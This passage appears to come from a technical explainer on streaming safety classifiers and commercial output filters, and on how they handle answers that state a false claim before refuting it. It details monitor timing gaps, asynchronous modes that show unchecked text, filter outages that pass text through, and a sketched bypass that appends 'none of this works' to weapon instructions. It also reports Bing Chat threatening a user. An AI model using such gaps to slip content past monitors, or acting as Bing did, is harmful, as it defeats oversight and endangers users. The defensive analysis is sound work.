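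SentGuard can also return a third verdict, "uncertain", for a prefix that shows signs of risk but not enough evidence to call it unsafe. This verdict suits a false claim that has not yet been refuted. SentGuard's prompt also states that the response may be incomplete, which Llama Guard 3's standard prompt does not. But the operator still has to choose whether an "uncertain" verdict lets the text through (the loose setting) or stops the answer (the strict setting). Yu and colleagues mainly used the strict setting in their streaming tests, so an "uncertain" verdict on an acceptable answer would count as a false positive.

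### What the tests found

On average over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within two sentences, and its streaming false-positive rate was 7.41 percent. Those two sentences are about 20 tokens, counted from the start of the answer, not from the first unsafe passage. Yu and colleagues' figures imply that SentGuard needed roughly 16 to 23 tokens to flag an unsafe answer on each of the five sets. Answers in one set averaged about 470 tokens, so SentGuard was probably relying mostly on the question and the tone of the opening. That is useful against a request for malware, but the refutation in the voting answer ends at token 30, after SentGuard would usually have reached a decision.

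The results on StreamSafe's own test set are the most relevant to refutations, because they compare verdicts on finished and unfinished text:

| Classifier | F1 on finished answers | Unsafe answers flagged within two sentences | Safe answers flagged at some prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.8 | 74.81% | 59.41% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 95.3 | 52.03% | 45.39% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0 | 30.77% | 27.06% |
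| GPT-5.5, with a prompt | 95.8 | 31.12% | 7.35% |
| SentGuard | 98.7 | 89.75% | about 4.8% |

(SentGuard's last figure is calculated from its average over the five sets.)

Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a version of Qwen3Guard that classifies full responses, scored an F1 of 95.3 on finished answers but flagged 45.39 percent of the safe ones at some prefix. The test set has 683 safe and 517 unsafe answers, so that F1 means at most 51 wrong verdicts on the finished texts. Even if all 51 were false positives, the model must have flagged about 260 safe answers, or 38 percent, partway through and then accepted them once they were complete.

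StreamSafe's answers include the model's written reasoning, which may explain why the figure is so high. A model that decides to refuse a harmful request often restates the request first, much as a myth-first answer states a false claim before refuting it. On the other four sets, the same classifier flagged between 5 and 20 percent of safe answers. These results are decent evidence that a classifier trained on complete answers does badly when an answer changes direction partway through, but few of these answers probably refute false claims.

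SentGuard's low false-positive rate on StreamSafe is partly due to its training data, which came from the same sources. On the Safe-RLHF test set, it flagged 15.2 percent of safe answers at some prefix, compared with 12.3 percent for Llama Guard 4. Yu and colleagues also trained a version without prefixes, which caught far fewer unsafe answers early (61 percent within two sentences on one set, compared with 89 percent for SentGuard). They don't give that version's false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether training on prefixes helps SentGuard avoid flagging acceptable answers.

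### Look-ahead

Wang and colleagues point out that a streaming classifier lacks the tokens the model has not written yet. A buffer can supply some of them, but only if the classifier reads beyond the text the service is about to release, which is called look-ahead.

Frost's filter shows the difference on a very small scale. It blocks an answer once two forbidden patterns have both appeared. In one of his examples, the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape". If the text so far ends in "color" and the next letter is an "s", the match disappears, because "colors" is a different word. The filter handles this correctly as long as "shape" is still missing. But once "shape" completes the pair, the filter blocks the answer at once, even though the next letter might have been an "s". This is the intended behavior, because the rules apply to the text so far, and in 101,653 test cases the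 filter made exactly the decisions they required. Reading one more character would settle whether the word is "shape" or "shapes", whereas the voting claim needs 20 more tokens.

A fixed look-ahead of 20 tokens is not enough, however. Suppose that the service releases each token once the classifier has approved the prefix ending 20 tokens later. The first token then waits for the verdict at token 21, where the text contains the claim and the attribution but no refutation, and a strict classifier flags it. The service also has to treat a flag on hidden text as a reason to wait. One rule that would work is:

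1. When the classifier approves a prefix, release everything up to that point.
2. When it flags a prefix, hold back everything since the last approved one and let the model keep writing.
3. If no later prefix passes within a set limit, or the answer ends, discard the held text and stop.

With this rule, the service holds the voting answer at token 10 and token 20 and releases all three parts together at token 30. The rule also works well for Llama 2's error, because no refutation arrives before the service reaches its limit, so the user never sees the claim.

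The cost is delay. If the refutation ends at token $b$, the model writes $v$ tokens a second and a check takes $D$ seconds, an answer that opens with the claim first appears after

$$\frac{b}{v} + D$$

seconds. At 50 tokens a second, and leaving out the check itself, the user waits 0.6 seconds if the refutation arrives at token 30. Few people would object to that. If it arrives at token 300, after more than 200 words about where the myth came from and why people believe it, the wait is 6 seconds. A limit of 100 tokens would keep the wait to 2 seconds but discard that answer.

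The wait affects only answers that the classifier flags, whereas a whole-answer buffer delays every answer. It also matters much less in the middle of an answer than at the start. A user who reads four words a second gets through a little over five tokens a second. If the service has already released 100 tokens when it reaches the myth, that user still has about 17 seconds of reading left, so even a 6-second hold should go unnoticed. At the start of the answer, the user would see a blank screen for those 6 seconds.

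Look-ahead works only if the classifier approves the text once it contains the refutation. A rule against answers that "contain" a false claim, like Llama Guard's, might still flag the text at token 30. The service would then hold the answer until it reached the limit and discard it.

More seriously, letting later text cancel an earlier flag would be dangerous for other kinds of content. A user could ask for weapon instructions followed by "none of this works", hoping that the last sentence gets the rest released. As with debouncing, the operator would have to set the rule by category, which SentGuard's output makes possible. The operator could also hold text back when the verdict is "uncertain" and stop the answer when it is "unsafe". Yu and colleagues suggest continued monitoring as one response to an "uncertain" verdict, but they did not test holding the text back in the meantime.

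### Chunk sizes in commercial filters

The largest cloud providers offer buffering as a setting, and the size of the buffer varies widely. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, has a filter called Guardrails with two streaming modes. In the default, synchronous mode, AWS holds back one or more chunks of text until the filter has scanned them. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks later chunks once it finds a violation. Asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information such as names, and for the voting answer it could show the claim and then block the refutation.

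AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters for Bedrock's agents. The first 50 characters of the voting answer are "You can cast your vote by text message, according", and the refutation is complete only at character 105. At this setting, synchronous mode has the same weakness as SentGuard, because it holds the claim back but decides on it too early. (Bedrock has no standard category for false claims, so this assumes that the developer has added a suitable rule.)

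AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* recommends a much longer interval for programming assistants. It describes a team of 15 developers who ran into usage limits because the filter checked a typical 5,000-character function 100 times. Raising the interval to 1,000 characters cuts the number of checks to five. The guide puts ordinary chat answers at 100 to 500 characters, so in synchronous mode a 1,000-character interval would hold back most of them until they were complete. AWS gives this advice to save money and capacity, but the longer interval would also let the filter check most refutations before it released the claim.

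The result also depends on how much earlier text the filter reads. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) tells developers to avoid splitting sentences and to carry over any necessary context from the previous batch. Its sample code, simplified for the demonstration, cuts the answer into batches of about 1,000 characters, even mid-sentence, and checks each one alone. If an answer began "All of the following claims are false" and then listed twenty myths, the second batch would contain only myths. A filter that enforces a rule against false claims could block that batch, even though the answer put the correction first.

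NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding filters to AI applications, carries text over from one chunk to the next. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk of 200 tokens, plus the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. The extra 50 tokens give the filter context for a refutation at the start of a chunk. They can't stop it from blocking a claim at the end of the previous chunk, because it has already checked that chunk. They also don't reach back far enough to include the opening line of a long list of myths.

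Large chunks incidentally give the filter some look-ahead. If a refutation ends 20 tokens after the claim, the filter misses it only when a chunk ends within those 20 tokens. If the claim is equally likely to fall anywhere in a chunk, the chance of this is 10 percent (20 in 200) with 200-token chunks and 40 percent with the 50-token chunks in NVIDIA's low-latency example. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting made-up statements, and warns that 128-token chunks may miss violations that run across a boundary. Small chunks should also cause wrong stops, because a boundary can separate a claim from its refutation.

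By default, however, NeMo Guardrails sends each token to the user before the filter has checked the chunk it belongs to. If the check fails, the stream ends with an error message, but the user has already received the text. If the developer turns off the "stream_first" setting, the filter checks each chunk before the user receives it. At 50 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk takes 4 seconds to fill. The voting answer is only 120 tokens long, so the filter would check it in one piece after 2.4 seconds.

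NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* compares waiting times over 20 requests to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The first text appeared after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. NVIDIA ran the streaming test with "stream_first" on, so no output check came before the first text. Buffering the whole answer therefore delays the first text by about 3 seconds, and a buffer that checks each chunk before releasing it would cause a shorter delay.

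Some products hold back the whole answer despite the delay. The security company F5 sells a filter that collects every chunk of the model's answer before checking it, and OpenAI's Guardrails library for developers also holds back the full text by default. Such a filter can include a refutation in its check wherever it appears in the answer.

### Holding text only on suspicion

OpenAI avoids delaying everyone by holding text back only when something looks wrong. For example, if a developer's customer may have been breaking OpenAI's policies, OpenAI may delay that person's answers while it runs additional checks. An answer starts to stream only if it passes. OpenAI describes this as an initial, milder measure, and it can block the person from its models entirely if it is highly confident of a violation.

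A system can also hold text back only when it detects a possible problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the internal activity of the two larger GPT-5.6 models as they write. If the activity suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then either blocks the answer or resumes the stream. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a check may make an answer take longer, and that a notice about a check does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

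These checks cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the voting answer would stream without a pause. But the design is close to the look-ahead rule above, since the first flag pauses the answer for a second check. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system as a whole caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of high-risk cybersecurity cases in deliberately difficult tests. It does not report how often a paused answer turned out to be acceptable, which would be more useful for judging how the pause affects refutations.

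If OpenAI or another provider applied the same design to false claims, the result would depend on whether the model kept writing before the second check ran. A check that ran immediately at token 10 could evaluate only the false claim, however good the classifier was. If the check waited 0.4 seconds while the model kept writing, it could evaluate the refutation as well.

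## Showing text at once and withdrawing it later

A service can also skip the buffer, sending each token as the model writes it and withdrawing the text if the classifier later finds a violation. Users then see the answer sooner. Holding back the whole answer added about 3 seconds of delay in NVIDIA's test, and users notice even the shorter delays from buffering in chunks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page from a toolkit for web developers, describes streaming on Azure as slow and arriving "in big chunks". According to the page, some users reported fixing this by letting Azure's filter run after the text has been sent.

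For the voting answer, the more important benefit is that the classifier can read more of the answer before it decides, because the user is not waiting for it. If it first checks at token 30, it reads the claim and the refutation together. A refutation that ends at token 300 would delay the text by up to 6 seconds with a look-ahead buffer, but it causes no delay here.

The drawback is that the user may read the text before the service withdraws it. Someone who reads four words a second finishes "You can cast your vote by text message" after 2 seconds and "The post is false" after a little over 5. If the answer disappears in between, this reader has seen the claim without its refutation, just as if the service had stopped at token 10.

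A delay therefore helps only if the classifier uses it to take in more text. If a check starts at token 10 and takes 3 seconds, the text disappears after 3.2 seconds, when the reader has finished the claim but not reached the refutation. The check doesn't cover the refutation, even though it has been on the screen for over two seconds. A fast check on the same ten tokens misleads fewer people, though the user still loses a correct answer. Microsoft estimates that its filters add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run, so the text could disappear after 0.3 seconds, when the reader is on the second word.

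The service can also show the whole answer and check it once, at the end. The classifier then can't miss a refutation by checking too early, but a plain error stays on the screen until the check is done. If the answer has $T$ tokens, the model writes $v$ tokens a second, the check takes $D$ seconds and the user reads $w$ words a second, then by the time of the withdrawal the user has read

$$w\left(\frac{T}{v} + D\right)$$

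words. For a 120-token answer at 50 tokens a second with a check of 0.1 seconds, this is 10 words, and Llama 2's false claim takes up the first eight. In a 500-token answer the user has read about 40 words, so a false claim 300 words in would disappear unread. (This assumes that people read from the top. Someone who skips to the end of a long answer could reach it sooner.)

A faster model gives the user less time to read the answer before it is withdrawn. At 200 tokens a second, the user would read only about three words of the 120-token answer before the check finished. But at that speed, holding back the whole answer until then would delay it by 0.7 seconds, so there would be little reason to show it unchecked.

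### How a withdrawal works

Many companies build a chat application on a model that another company runs. The provider of the model usually runs the classifier as well, but only the application controls the user's screen. A withdrawal takes five steps:

1. The provider sends each token to the application, which displays it, and passes a copy to the classifier.
2. The classifier finds a violation in text that the user can already see.
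3. The provider stops the stream and sends a signal that gives the reason.
4. The application recognises the signal and blanks the text, replaces it or adds a notice.
5. The application removes or marks the text in its own records, so that it does not come back when the user reopens the conversation.

If the developer has written no code for step 4, the text stays on the screen. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that the signal on Azure is a "finish reason" of "content_filter", and that each application must decide how to handle the incomplete text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives the equivalent as a stop reason of "refusal". According to the forum guide *Responses API streaming*, OpenAI's streams can end early with an incomplete answer (because of a length limit or a content filter, for example), a failed answer, or an error in the stream itself. An application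 that treats all of these as a lost connection could leave the false claim on the screen next to a "try again" button.

If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the answer through unfiltered and puts an error message in the filter results. The application has to look for that message, or it will treat an unchecked answer as an approved one.

Developers must also decide whether to keep withdrawn text in the conversation history, because the model reads earlier messages before it answers the next question. The model may build on the text if it stays, but has no record of what the user saw if it is removed. Mend's *Examples*, sample code for a third-party filtering library, removes the text. When a check fails during streaming, the program clears the entire terminal window, including earlier answers, and the next question continues from the last answer that passed. Another of the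 examples also drops the user's question, so if the user then asks "What was that about voting by text?", the model has no trace of the claim. For misconceptions, it would probably be better to leave a note in the history that states the claim and says it is false.

The application cannot delete some copies, such as screenshots and text that the user has pasted into a message. If the stream feeds another program, such as one that posts to social media, the false sentence may be public before the signal arrives. Microsoft does not store prompts or answers for filtering purposes, so developers who want to find out how often the filter withdraws refutations will need to keep their own logs.

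### What is left on the screen

The application can leave the user with a cut-off answer, a replacement message, or the answer plus a notice. Each has a quite different effect depending on whether the model was refuting a claim or making a mistake.

| What the application does | If the answer would have refuted the claim | If the answer is a plain error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cut-off answer | The claim stays and the refutation never arrives | The claim stays, without the made-up details that would have followed |
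| Deletes and replaces the answer | The user loses a correct answer and may remember the claim | The claim disappears, but the user may remember it |
| Keeps the answer and adds a notice | The refutation stays, with an unnecessary warning | The claim stays, with a warning |

Adding a notice does the least damage when the classifier mistakenly flags a refutation, as long as the service lets the model finish its answer. A notice is useless for weapon instructions, so an operator would again have to choose how to handle flagged text by category.

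The wording of the notice or replacement message also matters. A specific correction, such as "No US state lets you vote by text message," refutes the false claim. A generic apology or a warning like "This answer may contain mistakes" leaves the user to guess which part was wrong, or whether any of it was. Specific corrections are harder to produce because a classifier usually returns a category and a score, not the correct fact.

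Azure's groundedness check compares an answer with a document that the developer supplies. In "annotate" mode, it returns the position of the unsupported text (characters 27 to 127 in Microsoft's sample), so the application could highlight one sentence and link to the election office's page. In "filter" mode, it blocks the answer, and the sample result gives no position.

### Azure's two streaming modes

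Azure's standard filters have no general category for false claims, but they cover at least one kind. Microsoft rates texts that deny the Holocaust or other well-documented atrocities as medium-severity hate, and treats hate-related terms in educational or historical contexts as safe. An answer that states a denier's claim and then refutes it should therefore be safe as a whole, but its first sentence might not be safe on its own. Such an answer can trigger Azure's filters even if the developer has added no rule about misinformation.

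Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes two streaming modes. In the default mode, Azure buffers the answer and sends each chunk only after it passes the filters. If a chunk fails, Azure blocks it and returns an error, but the chunks already sent stay on the screen unless the application removes them.

In the asynchronous mode, Azure sends each token immediately and runs the filters alongside. (Amazon Bedrock's asynchronous mode, which AWS also offers as an alternative to buffering, makes a similar trade.) Azure reports the results in annotations, which are separate messages that contain no new text. Each annotation has three character positions:

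- The start offset and the end offset mark the stretch of text that the annotation covers.
- The check offset marks how far Azure has fully moderated the text. It never moves backwards.

In Microsoft's sample stream for the question "What is color?", the first annotation covers characters 44 to 198, with a check offset of 44. The second covers characters 44 to 571, with a check offset of 506, and arrives after the message that the model has finished.

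An application that stops listening when the model finishes would miss that second annotation. The second annotation also covers the earlier stretch again, so a "safe" verdict is provisional until the check offset has moved past that text. Positions are counted from the beginning of the prompt. "What is color?" is only 14 characters long, but the answer starts at 44, so the count apparently includes some hidden formatting before the answer. A developer who subtracted only the length of the question would black out the wrong words.

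The first annotation in that sample covers 154 characters of the answer. The refutation in the voting answer ends at character 105, so a first check of the same size would include it. However, this is only one sample from 2023, and Microsoft describes the offsets as low-granularity and does not promise a minimum size for a check.

Microsoft promises that when the filters find a violation, Azure will stop the stream and send the signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. In another of Microsoft's samples, the filter for copyrighted text stops an answer to a user who asked for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The annotation just before the stop covers 991 characters, all already sent. In the voting answer, 30 tokens take up 105 characters. At that ratio, 1,000 characters are about 290 tokens, which take nearly 6 seconds to write. The voting answer is only about 420 characters long,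 so the user could see all of it before the signal arrives.

Stopping the stream also cuts off any refutation that the model has not yet written, and no later annotation can reverse the decision. A developer can avoid this by setting the filter to annotate without blocking, then letting the answer finish and acting on the last annotation. Microsoft requires special approval for this setting on the standard categories, but not on optional checks such as groundedness.

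The newer guide, Microsoft's *Content streaming*, recommends the default mode where safety and compliance come first or where the application cannot remove text already shown, as with a customer-facing chatbot in a regulated industry. It recommends the asynchronous mode where speed is critical and the application can redact text and has other safety controls, as with internal development tools or creative writing assistants. An election office's public chatbot belongs in the first group. The default mode might not stop fewer of the chatbot's refutations, but it would keep users from seeing the claim that failed the filter.

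When Microsoft (2023) introduced the asynchronous mode, customers had to apply to use it, and their product had to fit a list of approved uses such as summarization and search. Now all customers can turn it on, though they take on some legal risk if they do. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what its models write, but warns that this promise may not cover text that the filter flags retroactively.

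### OpenAI's library and its mid-stream errors

OpenAI's Guardrails library holds back the full answer by default, but it also has a streaming mode. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* explains that this mode checks the user's input first, then streams the answer to the user while checking the output in parallel. OpenAI warns that text that violates the guardrails may briefly appear, and recommends this mode only for low-risk applications where speed matters.

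When a check fails, the library raises an exception, which interrupts the program. Developers can turn this off and read the results themselves, as OpenAI shows in its sample code for non-streamed requests. Turning it off is more useful for answers about misconceptions, because the program can then choose whether to delete the answer or add a notice.

OpenAI's moderation scores cover only finished text, so a developer who streams an answer and relies on them can only withdraw it after showing it. This timing suits refutations because the scores cover the refutation as well as the false claim. But OpenAI cautions that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A refutation could be flagged for the same reason, since it also has to mention what it rejects. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

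Portkey, a company whose software passes requests between applications and model providers, also checks a streamed answer only once it is complete. Its documentation calls the results "informational only", and the application must handle any retry or warning. By default, Portkey doesn't send the application the results, because the extra message containing them would not match OpenAI's format. The results are then only logged, so a developer could easily believe, wrongly, that the filter is protecting users.

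OpenAI can also interrupt a stream itself. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates as high or critical risk for cyberattacks. For customers with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI does not keep their data, it can reject individual requests that look suspicious. The application then receives a "cyber_policy" error, which may arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. For other customers, OpenAI acts against the account instead and may temporarily suspend its access to the model. OpenAI says its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

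These errors concern cyberattacks, and OpenAI describes nothing similar for misconceptions. But an application that handled a false-claim filter would have the same problem, because the error code would not remove the partial answer already on the screen.

### Bing Chat, DeepSeek and ChatGPT

Users of consumer chatbots have watched answers disappear. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist for the *New York Times*, asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about its darkest wishes. It wrote a list that included making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, and then a generic error message replaced the list. The same month, *Time* reported on a screen recording by the philosopher Seth Lazar that showed Bing Chat threatening him and the threats then disappearing.

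Roose attributed the deletion to a safety filter. He is very likely right, and the most natural explanation is that a classifier flagged the text after it had appeared, but both are inferences from what happened on the screen. Microsoft renamed the product Copilot later in 2023, so the episode is poor evidence about its current chatbots.

The chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar in January 2025. The *Guardian* described a user in Mexico who asked whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The app displayed a long, critical answer, then replaced it with a suggestion to talk about maths, coding and logic instead. The evidence about the mechanism is better in this case because anyone can download DeepSeek's model and run it without the app. Zeyi Yang of *WIRED* compared the app with copies of the model running elsewhere and traced the most direct censorship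 to DeepSeek's own service, although the model also had some bias from its training. This suggests that a separate filter acts on the model's output. It is unclear whether the app still deletes answers this way.

Neither chatbot was refuting a misconception, so these cases show only that users can read text before a service withdraws it. The deletions also made news, partly because people had seen the text and could record it. A user who sees a false claim about voting disappear may suspect that somebody is hiding the truth.

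ChatGPT's trouble with certain names is a closer example, although its answers stopped rather than disappeared. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Benj Edwards of *Ars Technica* listed other names that had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor. ChatGPT had earlier falsely said that Hood had gone to prison for bribery and had invented a harassment accusation against Turley. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

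OpenAI seems to have blocked Hood's and Turley's names to prevent false claims about them, but this is an inference from their history with ChatGPT. Such a filter also stops true statements, such as that Hood helped expose the bribery. Putting the fact first would not help, because the name triggers the filter regardless of what the sentence says. It is unclear whether ChatGPT still stops at any of these names.

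### Speech

A voice assistant cannot withdraw a sentence that the user has heard. It can discard unplayed audio or say something else. The same limit applies to written answers when a blind user's screen reader reads the text aloud as it appears.

On the other hand, a filter has more time when the answer is spoken, because speech is slow. At 150 words a minute, it takes about 3.2 seconds to say "You can cast your vote by text message". A model that writes 50 tokens a second finishes the voting answer in 2.4 seconds. If the assistant turns text into speech as the text arrives, a classifier can check the complete answer, including the refutation, before the user has heard the whole claim.

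This works only if the filter has text to check. OpenAI's moderation model does not classify audio, so an assistant that generates sound directly would need a transcript that is ready before the audio plays. If the filter stops the voice after "text message", the assistant should still say that no state allows it, because otherwise the listener would hear only the false claim.

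## Judging an answer by where it is heading

A service could also let the voting answer run past token 10 because it will probably end in a refutation. This forecasting approach gives a low score to a false claim that usually leads to a correction. Wang and colleagues give the basic argument for it, that a harmless continuation may resolve a suspicious opening. If the forecast is right, the user sees the whole answer without delay and the service has nothing to withdraw.

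The calculation for immediate stopping depended on $q$, the share of answers with a given opening that later refute it. A boundary detector does not use $q$, because "You can cast your vote by text message" is false whatever follows. At every token, a forecaster estimates a quantity very close to $q$.

Forecasting can also stop an answer earlier. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of "To build a bomb, first you must". These words contain no instructions, so a boundary detector may let them through. But most continuations would be harmful, so a forecaster should stop the answer there.

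### How StreamGuard scores a prefix

StreamGuard, the classifier that Kavumba and colleagues built, learns to predict how harmful the finished answer will be. For a question $x$ and a prefix $y_{\le t}$, the target is

$$V^*(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi}\big[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde y)\,\big]$$

Here $\tilde y$ is a possible continuation, $\pi$ is the probability distribution over continuations, and $O$ is a judge's harm score, from 0 to 1, for the prefix and continuation read together. Nobody can average over every possible continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate the target from a sample of $M$:

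$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O\big(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde y^{(m)}\big)$$

They do this in three steps for each prefix they select from a training answer:

1. Four language models (two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen2.5) each write four continuations, so $M = 16$.
2. The 8B full-response version of Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, scores the 16 completed answers.
3. The average of the 16 scores becomes the training target for that prefix.

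The last token of a training answer gets the answer's own label, safe or unsafe, because there is nothing left to predict.

All the sampling happens in training. In use, StreamGuard reads the text so far and outputs its prediction in 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, depending on model size. It stops the answer after two scores in a row above 0.5.

Suppose the judge gives 0.05 to a finished answer that refutes the voting claim and 0.95 to one that endorses it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) At token 10, 12 of the 16 continuations refute the claim and four endorse it, so the target is

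$$\frac{12 \times 0.05 + 4 \times 0.95}{16} = 0.275$$

At token 20, after the answer attributes the claim to a post, 15 of the 16 refute it and the target falls to about 0.11. Both targets are well below 0.5, so a classifier that had learned them would let the voting answer through.

With these scores, a threshold of 0.5 lets the answer continue as long as at least half of its likely continuations refute the claim. That may be too lenient. By the earlier calculation, at least 56 percent must refute it if the full error is twice as bad as the bare claim, and at least 83 percent if the full error is five times as bad. Those shares correspond to thresholds of 0.45 and 0.2. At 0.2, StreamGuard would stop the voting answer just after token 10. The operator still has to decide how bad an uncorrected error is, but can express that decision as a single threshold.

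Unlike debouncing and look-ahead, forecasting doesn't need separate settings for weapons and for false claims. If an answer gives working weapon instructions and then says "none of this works", a good judge still scores the finished answer as harmful, so all 16 continuations and the forecast would score high. But forecasting can also block refutations if the judge's rule covers any answer that "contains" a false claim, as Llama Guard's elections rule does. Under that rule, every continuation of the voting claim scores 0.95 and StreamGuard stops the answer at token 11.

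StreamGuard is more similar to the earlier classifiers than the word "forecasting" suggests. Anthropic's output classifier also learns what share of the endings to each opening are harmful, but it learns from one real ending at a time. StreamGuard gets a less noisy target from each example, and the share it learns depends more on the four sampled models than on the mix of answers in the training data.

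Qwen also samples continuations, but only to place a boundary. In the invented example, 25 percent of the continuations sampled at token 10 endorse the claim. That is below Qwen's 85 percent threshold, so its method would not put the boundary there either.

In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Ant Group objects to the computation needed to generate and judge several continuations for every prefix. For a 120-token answer, sampling 16 continuations at every token before the last means generating about 1,900. Kavumba and colleagues found that a version trained with continuations sampled at roughly every eighth token did about as well as the standard one. It would need only about 240 continuations for the same answer.

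### Results on harmful answers

Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on the 813 unsafe answers that Qwen had used to test the timing of its own streaming classifier. They counted a stop as on time if it came before the end of the sentence that annotators had marked as the start of the unsafe content. They also measured false positives on XSTest's safe answers to questions that tend to sound dangerous. The table compares StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode.

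| Classifier | Stopped on time | Never stopped | Safe XSTest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 1B | 92.9% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 88.3% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard, 3B | 92.4% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 91.0% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard catches more harmful answers at every model size, but its false positives don't change consistently. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on another streaming classifier, gives XSTest counts that work out to about 368 safe answers. The difference at 8B is therefore less than one answer, and the difference between the 3B and 4B models is about four.

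A classifier can catch more unsafe answers simply by flagging more answers, so false-positive rates matter when reading the other columns. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) measured this effect on the same 813 answers in *Run One, Get Two*. The smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7 percent of the unsafe answers with a threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of a separate set of safe answers, and 61.0 percent when that limit was 1 percent. StreamGuard's gain at 8B is the most convincing because the false-positive rates there are almost equal. At 3B, some of the gain may come from flagging more readily.

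The timing test is weak evidence about forecasting in particular. In 91 percent of the answers, the marked sentence comes first, so StreamGuard has hardly any harmless text from which to predict the harm. A stop at the first token would also count as on time. All 813 answers are unsafe, so the test cannot show whether StreamGuard recognises an opening that leads to a refutation. XSTest could in principle show this, but its answers concern sensitive topics in general, and the result there was a draw.

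Kavumba and colleagues also trained versions that used the highest or the lowest of the 16 scores instead of the average. Adding the voting claim's invented score at token 10 shows what each choice would mean for a refutation:

| Training target | Voting claim at token 10 (invented) | Stopped on time | Safe XSTest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.95 | 95.1% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 0.275 | 92.6% | 4.5% |
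| Lowest score | 0.05 | 82.5% | 4.1% |

A filter that uses the highest score will stop the voting answer if even one of the 16 continuations endorses the false claim, while a filter that uses the lowest will let Llama 2's error through if just one continuation refutes it. The average is the sensible default, though an operator who cares mainly about weapons might reasonably prefer the highest.

### Innocent questions with wrong answers

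Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts. They considered this sufficient because, in their datasets, only unsafe prompts have unsafe answers. They presumably gave every prefix of an answer to a safe prompt the target "safe".

This shortcut is reasonable for bomb-making but fails for misconceptions. "Can I vote by text message?" is an innocent question, and it can lead to a refutation or to an error like Llama 2's. If every answer to such a question has the target "safe", the classifier learns to let both through. The refutation gets through only because the classifier has stopped checking for false claims in this kind of exchange. A developer who wanted StreamGuard to enforce a rule about voting would also have to sample continuations for ordinary voter questions and include wrong answers among the training examples.

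Lenin and colleagues found that a streaming classifier can come to rely surprisingly heavily on the prompt. They built 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one is safe and the other turns harmful partway through. Nearly all the harmful examples used to train their first classifier were harmful from the first token. This classifier flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9 percent of pairs, both answers in 45.8 percent, and neither in 40.4 percent. It never flagged only the safe answer, a mistake that a classifier using the content of the answers would sometimes make. Lenin and colleagues conclude that its decisions were based on the prompt.

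On the harmful answers, this classifier typically raised its first flag 40 tokens before the harm began. In a timing test like the one by Kavumba and colleagues, that would count as excellent. A forecaster should use the prompt, because it is strong evidence of where an answer is heading. But if a user asks for a post saying that people can vote by text, and the model instead explains why the claim is false, a classifier that looks only at the request will stop the explanation.

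StreamGuard is probably less prone to this because its targets differ between prefixes of answers to the same unsafe prompt. If a model starts to refuse, most continuations will also be refusals, so the target falls. But Kavumba and colleagues report no test on matched pairs, so it is unclear how much StreamGuard relies on the answer.

To reduce false positives, Lenin and colleagues trained the classifier a second time, on about 106,000 answers in which each safe answer was paired with an unsafe answer to the same prompt. They then averaged the retrained classifier's weights with the original's. The resulting classifier flagged 5.4 percent of safe XSTest answers, down from 14.1 percent, and false positives across six test sets fell by 38 percent.

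The twins were important. In an earlier attempt, Lenin and colleagues simply relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false-positive rate, but recall fell by 17 points because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. In another attempt, the two answers in each pair came from different language models. The classifier then got 88 percent of the test pairs right, but its scores on the standard benchmarks hardly improved, probably in part because it had learned to recognise each model's writing style.

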